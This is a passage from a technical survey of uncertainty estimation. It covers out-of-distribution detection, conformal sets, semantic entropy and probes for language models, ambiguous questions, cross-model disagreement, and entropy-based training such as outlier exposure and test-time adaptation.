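|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap causes more loss than extrapolation and noise, and it causes most of the loss on the harder datasets. This division assumes that the fitted density is accurate. If a better density could separate more of the images, part of the 7.4 points attributed to overlap would belong to extrapolation and noise, so the overlap figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

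Li and colleagues provide evidence that this happens. They trained a linear classifier directly on the features of familiar and foreign images and treated its errors as unavoidable overlap. A real detector could not be trained this way, because the foreign images are not available in advance. They also restricted a distance score to the most informative directions in feature space, chosen using the foreign images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four networks trained on ImageNet. For the two vision transformers, it removed almost all of the gap between the distance score and the linear classifier. The features therefore still contain much of the information that a density or distance score misses, but irrelevant directions obscure it. The useful directions differ between foreign datasets, so nobody can select them without knowing which foreign inputs to expect.

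Pre-training reduces the problem. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an EfficientNet that had been pre-trained on ImageNet, using satellite, cancer, pet, flower and bean images in turn, and again treated the other four sources as out-of-distribution. The mean AUROC was 99.5% for entropy and 100% for density. Pre-training probably helps because the network keeps features that its final task doesn't need. But these five sources also look very different from each other, so the comparison with the first experiment does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

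Li and colleagues doubt that any of these scores can work reliably, because classifiers aren't trained to distinguish their classes from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a distance score had an AUROC of only 53.7%. Entropy is computed from the same features, so it also can't separate images whose features coincide. They add that entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether any label is right. They argue that ensembles, larger models and training on outliers don't solve these problems.

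The argument shows that no fixed score on a classifier's output can detect every kind of foreign input, so a good AUROC on one foreign dataset guarantees little about the next. The measured AUROCs are still valid, and Li and colleagues themselves describe maximum probability as highly competitive on current benchmarks. The dogs also fit the filtering explanation, since they have many of the features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks.

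### CIFAR-10, ImageNet-O and the choice of foreign images

The tests by Mukhoti and colleagues show how much the choice of foreign images matters. In the first three columns, the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the ensembles had five members. In the last, the networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and the ensemble had three. The numbers are AUROCs in per cent:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-O |
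|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 50.7 |
| Energy | 94.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 53.9 |
| Feature density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 59.4 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 55.5 |

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, entropy scores 2 to 4 points below the best result. On ImageNet-O it performs at chance, including with two other network designs, where it scored 50.4% and 50.5%.

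The way researchers built ImageNet-O partly explains this. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way. They then kept only images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those 1,000 classes with high confidence, and chose 2,000 visually clear ones by hand. The images are also closer to the training data than those in most tests. For example, ImageNet contains triceratops, and ImageNet-O contains the similar-looking Tyrannosaurus rex.

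High confidence nearly always means low entropy, so this procedure removes most of the images that entropy would have detected. If it kept only out-of-distribution images with less entropy than the median in-distribution image, entropy's AUROC on the network used for selection could not exceed 50%, however well entropy worked before selection. The exact score on ImageNet-O therefore depends on how strict the selection was, and does not estimate how well entropy detects new classes in general.

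The result is still informative because Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks they had trained themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the images misled networks that weren't used to select them. Different networks thus tend to be confident about the same foreign images, and comparing ensemble members can't fully expose this weakness. Mutual information did only 4 to 6 points better than predictive entropy with the three designs. Density's advantage should also be read with caution, since the selection worked against confidence scores and not directly against density.

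### Set size under shift

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. Suppose a prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15, a threshold chosen for 90% coverage on photographs taken in clear weather. If fog lowers the probability of the correct label below 0.15 in 40% of the photographs, the sets contain the correct label for only 60% of them. Coverage is zero for inputs from a new class, because no prediction set can contain the correct label.

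Set size doesn't reliably reveal the shift. With a plain threshold of 0.15, any output whose top probability is above 0.85 gives a set of one label, because the other labels share less than 0.15. Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that a ReLU classifier's sets shrink to one label along almost every ray from the origin, whatever the threshold. At least 98.7% of their clipped noise images received a confidence above 95%, so any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 would give each of those images a set of one label, the same size as for an easy photograph.

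Set size can also mislead when the network is uncertain, as these outputs of a ten-class network show for a threshold of 0.15:

| Output | Entropy (nats) | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.991 for one class, 0.001 for each of the others | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.3 for each of three classes, the rest spread evenly | 1.51 | 3 |
| 0.1 for every class | 2.30 | 0 |

The third set is empty because no label reaches the threshold. If smaller sets are taken to mean more certainty, the most uncertain output looks like the most certain one. The method of Meinke and Hein would produce such outputs far from the data, so anyone combining it with a plain threshold has to treat an empty set as a warning. Adaptive prediction sets work better here, because at a calibrated level of 0.9 they include nine of the ten equally probable labels. But they don't protect against confident errors, since a single label with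 a probability of 0.991 already exceeds that level.

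## Entropy in language models: tokens, meanings and ambiguous questions

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model answers in free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways and most sentences can acceptably continue in many ways. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about a Swedish lake. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so high entropy there suggests that the model doesn't know it. "Vänern is" could continue with "a", "the", "located" or many other words, so even a model that knows everything about the lake should have high entropy there.

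Much of the token entropy in ordinary text seems to be of this harmless kind. When Ahdritz and colleagues ran small and large models on the same text, their entropies at each token were strongly correlated, even though the large models had learned much more.

The problem remains when one considers whole answers instead of single tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the entropy over all possible answers splits into two parts:

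$$H(\text{wording}) = H(\text{meaning}) + \sum_c P(c)\, H(\text{wording} \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is a meaning and $P(c)$ is the total probability of all answers that express it. The second term measures how much the wording can vary for the same meaning, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, keeps only the first term. The usual procedure has three steps:

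1. Sample several answers to the same question. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, for example, draw ten.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. Another model judges for each pair whether each answer implies the other.
3. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose that ten answers to "What does the Swahili word kichwa mean?" are:

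| Answer | Times sampled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Head." | 4 | Head |
| "It means head." | 2 | Head |
| "Kichwa means head." | 1 | Head |
| "Tail." | 2 | Tail |
| "It means tail." | 1 | Tail |

If we treat each answer's share of the sample as its probability, the entropy over the five wordings is 1.47 nats, an effective size of 4.4. The entropy over the two meanings is 0.61 nats, an effective size of 1.8.

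The grouping isn't always this easy. If a question asks where in England someone was born, "York" implies "Yorkshire" but not the other way round, so the two answers go into different groups and raise the entropy even if both are true. Sampling can also make the estimated entropy too low. If an answer has a probability of 5%, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. And if the model has wrongly learned that "kichwa" means tail and gives that answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero.

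### Gradients and semantic entropy probes

Sampling is the step that breaks differentiability. In principle, semantic entropy is a smooth function of the weights, because each $P(c)$ is a sum of products of softmax probabilities and the grouping depends only on the texts. Its gradient is

$$\nabla H = -\sum_c \log P(c)\, \nabla P(c)$$

But there are too many possible answers to sum over. With a finite sample, a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the sampled texts, so the counts in the table and the entropy computed from them stay the same. Gradients also can't pass through the yes-or-no judgements in the grouping step. One can estimate the true gradient by averaging $-\log P(c)\,\nabla \log p(s)$ over sampled answers $s$, where $c$ is the meaning of $s$, but the estimate is noisy and again requires many samples.

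Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes in 2024. A probe is a small model, often linear, that takes a network's internal activations as input. To train it, one samples answers to a set of questions, computes the semantic entropy for each question, and fits the probe to predict that entropy from the activations. The probe can then estimate the entropy for a new question from one pass through the network, without sampling. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe a similar, later method by Vashurin and colleagues, which uses middle-layer activations to predict how consistent sampled answers would be.

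The probe's output is differentiable with respect to the activations, which restores a gradient, but it is the gradient of a prediction of semantic entropy. An optimiser could lower the probe's output by shifting the activations along the direction the probe uses, without making the sampled answers more consistent. Even a perfect probe would assign zero to a consistent mistake, as semantic entropy does.

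### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes for a target closer to missing knowledge. The true probabilities of the next token in ordinary text are unknown, so they used a larger model's predictions instead. When the small model is uncertain about a token, they count its uncertainty as epistemic if the large model is almost certain, and as aleatoric if the large model is also uncertain. The probe predicts which case applies from the small model's activations alone.

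The main tests used LLaMA and Pythia models from 2023 and Wikipedia articles written after LLaMA's training data ended, so that the large LLaMA models could not simply have memorised the text. To stop the probe from relying on the small model's entropy, the researchers kept only tokens where that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats). The large model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same range. They balanced the two classes and also matched them on the preceding token, because a full stop, for example, nearly always leaves the next word open. The results are AUROCs in per cent, for linear probes trained only on Wikipedia:

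| Small and large model | Best use of small model's entropy | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 54 | 94 | 82 | 79 | 88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 54 | 93 | 79 | 81 | 88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 59 | 87 | 67 | 76 | 80 |

On Wikipedia, the LLaMA probes classified 85% to 86% of tokens correctly. The artificial gap between the two classes made the task easier, and without it, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell to about 75%.

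The activations clearly contain information that the entropy lacks, but it is less clear that they represent the model's own ignorance. Among tokens with equally high entropy, a probe can do well by recognising where the text requires one specific item, such as a date or a surname. This is a property of the text, but it is still useful because high entropy where only one continuation is right indicates missing knowledge.

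The large model is also an imperfect stand-in. If neither model knows a date, the label marks the text as open-ended, so training leads the probe to overlook the facts that are hardest to know. The test also excludes tokens about which the small model is confidently wrong, because their entropy is too low.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that does not use the large model. They added one of the small model's candidate next tokens to a copy of the text, placed this copy before the original text, and had the small model predict the next token again. They hypothesized that the model will copy the suggested token if it is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, but not if it is uncertain because the text has many possible continuations. This resembles full conformal prediction, which refits a network to a candidate label and measures how much the label's probability rises, except that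 the candidate is placed in the context and the weights stay fixed.

For LLaMA 7B, judged against the 30B model, the lowest entropy after any suggestion had an AUROC of 71%, compared with 56% for the original entropy. For LLaMA 30B, judged against the 65B model, the figures were 61% and 55%. For three small Pythia models, the lowest entropy had an AUROC of 53% to 54%, close to chance. The method depends on how readily a model copies from its context, which induction heads and entropy neurons also influence, so it may fail because of the copying rather than because the model lacks information about uncertainty.

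### Why one right answer makes the difference

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why entropy works on standard question sets. They define epistemic uncertainty as $D(p^* \,\|\, p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution over meanings, $p^*$, to the model's distribution, $p$. If a question has only one right answer, $y^*$, this divergence equals $-\log p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a spread-out distribution can't give much probability to any answer, including the right one. With three possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.80 nats means that no answer has a probability above about 0.71, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least about 0.34 nats.

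Low entropy gives only a statistical guarantee. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.99 on 60% of the questions. Each of these confident answers that is wrong has a loss of at least 4.6 nats. If the model's average loss over all the questions is 0.5 nats, at most 18% of the confident answers can be wrong, since 0.5/(0.6 × 4.6) = 0.18.

However, the average loss must be measured on the same kind of questions. On questions about an unfamiliar subject it might be 3 nats, and the calculation then could not rule out that every confident answer is wrong. Low entropy is therefore reassuring mainly where there is already evidence that the model performs well.

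Neither guarantee holds when several answers can be right. For any output $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might equal $p$, and then the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under $p$, and then the epistemic uncertainty is at least $\log K$. No function of $p$ can distinguish these cases. This generalises the comparison between the fair coin and "kichwa".

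Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. If each member is certain of a different answer and the truth is uniform over those answers, mutual information is at its maximum even though the average prediction is exactly right. This example depends on their definition, which measures error rather than knowledge. Every member is badly wrong, and only the average matches the truth. The example shows that mutual information can fail to track the error of the average prediction, but it hardly shows that the members know the answer.

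### Questions with known answer distributions

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a probability for each. They took two existing question sets and counted how often each answer occurs with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. They used another model to check that the passages state the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of (0.35, 0.36, 0.29) and an entropy of 1.09 nats. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from a second body of text gave similar distributions.

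They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B (both 2024) and Gemma 3 12B (2025), each before and after training to follow instructions. The figures are the chance, in per cent, that a score ranks two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, so 50 is again a random ranking. Each range covers the six models, except that the ensembles combine three models:

| Score | TriviaQA, one right answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
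|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91 | 52–59 | 57–67 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 69–79 | 49–56 | 56–64 |
| Linear probe on activations | 65–75 | 57–65 | 56–59 |
| Non-linear probe on activations | 69–80 | 56–64 | 61–62 |
| Mutual information, three models | 85–87 | 50–51 | 58–60 |

Every score lost most of its usefulness. For many scores, the ranking even tended to reverse on the most ambiguous questions. This follows from the definition, because a confident output is necessarily far from the truth when the truth is spread over many answers.

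The definition also makes the results look worse than most users would find them. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", the Wikipedia counts give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" otherwise is never wrong, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 0.89 nats. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the Wikipedia frequencies even with unlimited data. The size of the measured collapse depends on those frequencies, though the theoretical argument does not.

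Simulation gives true probabilities without this assumption. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) specify an artificial world, such as one in which hidden factors determine whether a journal accepts a paper. They write a memo that reveals only some of the factors, then calculate the exact probability of acceptance given the memo. For one memo it is 0.860. A model that reports this probability has an entropy of 0.40 nats, none of which is ignorance about the memo. A model that reports 0.70 has an avoidable additional expected loss of 0.07 nats.

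In the test, 16 models each received 25 memos with known outcomes for each test case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average avoidable loss in peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds, company defaults and covert messages between AI systems. The test concerns the probabilities models report for yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't establish whether entropy would reveal the avoidable part.

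Dai and colleagues show how hard it is to measure noise from ordinary data. They used the exact probabilities to check a standard nearest-neighbour estimate of the lowest error rate any model could achieve. In two of the three worlds, the estimate often remained too high even with 4,000 samples. Subtracting such an estimate from a model's total error would understate how much of that error comes from missing knowledge.

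### Several right answers and unclear questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use a target closer to what users care about, namely whether the response is acceptable. They built 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has more than one acceptable answer. The third is the single-answer question with a key detail removed, so the only acceptable response is to ask what the user means. GPT-5 rewrote the questions and people checked them.

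The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which captures how much better the remaining responses become when one discards the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. The results are averages over GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from 2024 and 2025:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
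|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 uncertainty scores in the test did worse when questions had more than one right answer. One reason is that having several right answers raises the scores of correct responses. If a model knows twenty desert animals and names each with equal probability, each correct answer has a probability of 5% and a surprisal of 3.0 nats. Sampled answers will also differ in meaning, so grouping them by meaning doesn't help.

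Unclear questions can instead leave the scores low. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They answered under one interpretation, often giving the same answer repeatedly. For Gemma 3 12B, the only model with score distributions plotted in the paper's main text, the scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. The model may well have the right answer under that interpretation, but its response doesn't account for the possibility that the user meant something else.

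The drop is much smaller than in the tests by Tomov and colleagues. Semantic entropy still had a ratio of 0.43 on questions with several right answers, well above the 0 that a random order would get. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but part of the contrast probably comes from the different targets. A model that always says "Elsa" counts as correct here, while Tomov and colleagues penalise it for neglecting Anna.

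Average token entropy did as well as semantic entropy on single-answer questions, although it needs only one response. There are few ways to word a short answer, so removing differences in wording gains little. Stated confidence varied far more between models, with a ratio on single-answer questions of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Correcting for ambiguity

If entropy indicates errors mainly on clear questions, knowing which questions are clear should help predict errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to predict from uncertainty scores whether an answer is wrong, then gave it information about ambiguity. One version uses separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and an estimate of ambiguity determines how much weight each gets.

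One of their examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", where both 256 and 21 are valid answers, depending on whether one counts all levels or only those before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave a 74% chance of error, while a version that also used the ambiguity estimate gave almost 0%.

The table has prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B (2025), with the two-network version. "True labels" means that the system was told which questions are ambiguous, using human labels for AmbigQA and labels from another language model for TriviaQA:

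| Uncertainty score and question set | No correction | True labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| Iterative prompting, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Iterative prompting, in the last row, measures how much a model's answer changes when earlier answers appear in the prompt. True ambiguity labels don't improve this score at all, but predicted ambiguity nearly triples it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. But the difference is so large that the estimate probably also carries other information about errors. The columns with true labels therefore better show what ambiguity itself contributes. In those columns,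 the gain is 0.03 to 0.05 for semantic entropy and at most 0.02 for all six scores combined. The researchers also chose their settings on the same questions they used to report these results, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new questions.

Detecting ambiguity is difficult too. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate had an AUROC of 73% on AmbigQA and 62% on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy alone barely detects ambiguity. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC on AmbigQA was 54%, compared with 73% for middle-layer activations from the same model. As in the tests with a larger stand-in model, the activations contain information about the text that the entropy doesn't.

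Another approach, suggested by the title of *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), is to look at the possible readings of a question before its answers. The entropy of the answers splits into the average entropy left once the reading is fixed and the entropy due to uncertainty about the reading. If a question has two equally likely readings with different answers, and the model always answers each reading correctly, the entropy is 0.69 nats. All of it comes from the readings, and asking the user which one they meant would remove it. If the model always answers under one reading without saying so, the entropy of its answers is zero, but a list of readings would still reveal the ambiguity.

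### Confident errors and disagreement between models

None of these corrections detects when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true, so they miss stable errors. This is accurate, but consistency still gives some information about whether an answer is true. If a model does well overall on questions with one right answer, the bounds of Tomov and colleagues imply that stable errors on those questions must be fairly rare.

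Comparing different models can expose some of the remaining errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar a model's answers are to each other and to those of other models. Its epistemic term is the first similarity minus the second. If one model always answers "1912" and another always answers "1915", each is perfectly consistent, but the epistemic term is high.

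The experiments used ten tasks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly from 2024. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the epistemic term was clearly higher for wrong answers than right ones. Adding it to the model's own inconsistency raised the average AUROC for detecting errors on every task, including by 15 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The amount of computation was comparable, because two answers from each of five models replaced ten answers from one. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o (2024) and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

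Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic term was more useful when models disagreed less. It worked best on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right, such as translation from German, and worst on summarisation. When many different answers are acceptable, models disagree without any of them being wrong, so disagreement has the same weakness as entropy on open-ended questions.

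It also fails when the models share a mistake, as in an ensemble trained on mislabelled foxes. On TriviaQA, a larger and more capable second model improved the score more than a smaller one did. To that extent, the method checks an answer against a more capable model, which is useful but different from measuring the first model's own uncertainty.

### Chains of reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the entropy of the final answer token can be low even when the model is uncertain about the answer. Suppose half of a model's chains for a maths problem end in 12 and half in 15. The entropy over the answers of many chains is 0.69 nats, but the entropy of the final token in each chain is close to zero because the preceding steps have already fixed the result. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the chain, which can't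 be measured from one chain alone.

The entropy of the tokens inside the chain reflects choices of wording and method as well as real doubt about a step. Averaging it over the chain would hide where the doubt arises, which is a reason to trace uncertainty from step to step, as Grünefeld and colleagues do. Goloburda and colleagues left reasoning models out of their tests because chains can diverge and early errors can carry through to the end.

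Hamidieh and colleagues included one task with written-out reasoning, the GSM8K school maths problems. Accuracy on the 80% of answers with the lowest uncertainty was 54.8% when they measured uncertainty by a model's own consistency and 54.2% when they added disagreement, so adding it did not improve accuracy at this cut-off. They attribute small gains of this kind to valid answers that differ in style. Two correct solutions can reach the same number in different ways, and comparing only the final numbers would remove that difference.

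A maths problem then becomes a question with one short right answer, and for such questions entropy over meanings is a usable sign of missing knowledge. Further training can weaken that sign, even for these questions. In the TriviaQA tests by Tomov and colleagues, training to follow instructions lowered the figure for semantic entropy from 91% to 76% for Gemma 3 12B and from 87% to 73% for Qwen2.5 14B, but raised it from 80% to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B.

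## Training and explaining networks with the entropy gradient

Training a language model to follow instructions changes the entropy of its output as a by-product. Researchers also change entropy deliberately by including it in the loss, and they trace its gradient back to the input to explain why a network is uncertain. The gradient contains no information about which answer is right, so the result depends on which inputs they apply it to and how accurate the network already is.

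### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds inputs from outside the training data, where ordinary training leaves the output unconstrained. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained classifiers and a collection of images that belong to none of the classes, and continued training with the loss

$$-\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_i \log p(i \mid x')$$

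where $x$ is a familiar image with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The second term is lowest when the output for the outlier is uniform. Apart from the factor $\lambda$, its gradient with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$.

Maximising the entropy of the network's output on outliers would have the same optimum as this loss, but a much weaker gradient where the network is confident. If the network outputs (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) for an outlier, the gradient with respect to the largest logit has a magnitude of 0.66 for this loss and 0.014 for entropy.

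For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from a large collection of small web images. For the other two classifiers below, they came from ImageNet-22K without the usual 1,000 classes. The table gives the AUROC of maximum probability in per cent, averaged over eight foreign sources that were not used as outliers in training, and separately for the source most like the training data:

| Trained on | Average: before | After | Most similar source | Before | After |
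|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The effect carries over well to images very different from the outliers used in training. A house-number classifier trained with only natural images as outliers also got better at detecting emojis. But three of the eight sources in each average are artificial noise or blobs, which inflates the averages. *OpenOOD v1.5*, a 2023 benchmark, also notes that most outlier datasets in the literature are far from the training data.

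The results for similar images are uneven. The improvement on other ImageNet classes is large, probably because the training outliers came from the same larger collection. The networks in the table hardly improved on CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar scenes.

The choice of outliers also matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting other outliers. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with different outliers and tested them on Tiny ImageNet. Outliers generated to resemble the training data helped most, and images of house numbers helped least.

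Teaching a network to be uncertain about unusual images can make it worse at recognising unusual images of known classes. Li and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of them trained with outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new classes, though not of MNIST digits, and reduced accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%, but that error rate doesn't measure accuracy on shifted images.

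*AOE* (2026) argues that a uniform target erases useful differences between classes. A fox, for example, resembles a dog more than a truck, and a uniform output loses this information. The paper therefore uses the network's own output, softened by a learned temperature, as the target. It proves that this target preserves more of the differences between classes, but that alone does not guarantee better detection.

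### Lowering entropy on test images

Test-time adaptation moves entropy in the opposite direction. Suppose a classifier trained on clear photographs has to work in fog, and nobody has labelled any foggy photographs. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, observed that predictions with lower entropy are more often correct on corrupted images, and used entropy as a loss that needs no labels. Their method processes the test images in batches:

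1. Normalise each channel of the features using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch instead of those from training.
2. Predict the labels.
3. Compute the gradient of the average entropy with respect to the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies after normalising, and take one step to lower the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, which limits how far the network can drift from its training. Using a batch also helps, because the same scales and shifts must lower the entropy of many images at once. With a single image, the optimiser could simply give all the probability to the top class.

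The error rates in per cent were:

| Test | No adaptation | Step 1 only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severely corrupted | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100, severely corrupted | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| Trained on house numbers, tested on MNIST | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
| Trained on MNIST, tested on house numbers | 71.3 | not given | 79.8 |

On the corrupted CIFAR images, most of the improvement comes from the new normalisation statistics, which do not involve entropy. The entropy gradient reduces the error by another 3 to 5 points there, and from 49.9% to 44.0% on corrupted ImageNet. In the last row, the network starts out wrong about most images, and lowering the entropy makes its predictions worse.

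*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) questions whether the method works by reinforcing predictions that are already correct. It excluded 45% of the images, whose average entropy was 1.85 compared with 2.84 for the whole dataset, and also tried excluding images by their initial entropy. It concludes that accuracy and entropy on individual images may matter less to the method's success than researchers had thought.

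### Collapse to one class

The average entropy is also close to zero if the network confidently gives every image the same label. Suppose two photographs have a "cat" probability of 0.7 and a third has 0.3, with "dog" as the only alternative, and the optimiser can change only a shift that it adds to all three "cat" logits. Initially, raising the shift lowers the entropy of each of the first two photographs at a rate of 0.18 and raises the entropy of the third at the same rate. The average therefore falls as the shift rises, so the optimiser raises it. Once the third photograph's "cat" probability passes 0.5, raising the shift lowers all three entropies, and the network ends up certain that all three photographs show cats.

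*CAMA* (2026) proves that if a network ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, the average entropy $L$ sets a lower limit on that class's average probability. One such limit is $e^{-L}$, because the largest probability is never below one over the effective size. At an average entropy of 0.10 nats, the class has an average probability of at least 0.90. The result is correct, but it assumes that the predicted labels have already collapsed to one class. *CAMA* argues that the ranking persists because the entropy gradient favours each image's top logit. That holds if the optimiser can adjust the logits directly, but with shared parameters one image's update can change another's ranking, as it did for the third photograph.

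Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, tracked the process in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with artificial snow. Under Wang and colleagues' method, the logit vectors quickly grew longer and increasingly pointed in the same direction.

Researchers have proposed several safeguards:

- **Skipping uncertain images.** According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), a method called EATA updates only on images whose entropy is below a threshold. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports the reason, which is that adapting on high-entropy images can reduce accuracy.
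- **Looking for flat regions.** *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) combines such a threshold with a search for weights where small changes hardly affect the entropy, and adds a penalty against collapse of the features.
- **Rewarding variety across the batch.** One can maximise the entropy of the batch's average prediction minus the average entropy of its predictions. This is the formula for mutual information, applied to images instead of ensemble members. It is zero when all images get the same output, but it can mislead if the batch really contains only cats.
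- **Comparing two outputs.** Chen and colleagues insert a small linear layer before the classifier and minimise the entropy of the resulting output. They add a penalty for its distance from the output without the extra layer, which they treat as fixed when computing the gradient.

Chen and colleagues note that thresholds do not remove the collapsed solution, since training on the remaining images can still lead to it. A threshold also keeps images that the network classifies confidently but wrongly. They claim that collapse is not a minimum under their own design, but if both outputs give the same class all the probability, the entropy and the distance are both zero. Any protection against collapse must therefore come from how training proceeds. They do report that in the snow test the length of the logits grew slowly and then levelled off.

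### Minimising entropy to improve reasoning

In 2025, several groups applied the same idea to language models. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Wang and colleagues (not the group behind *Tent*) with first noticing that an entropy loss alone can improve reasoning, and Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of it. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) summarises two results. Gao and colleagues trained for ten steps on a single, carefully chosen problem, without its answer, and reported larger gains than from reinforcement learning on thousands of problems. Agarwal and colleagues lowered the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it was answering, without changing its weights, and it matched or exceeded GPT-4o and other 2024 models on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

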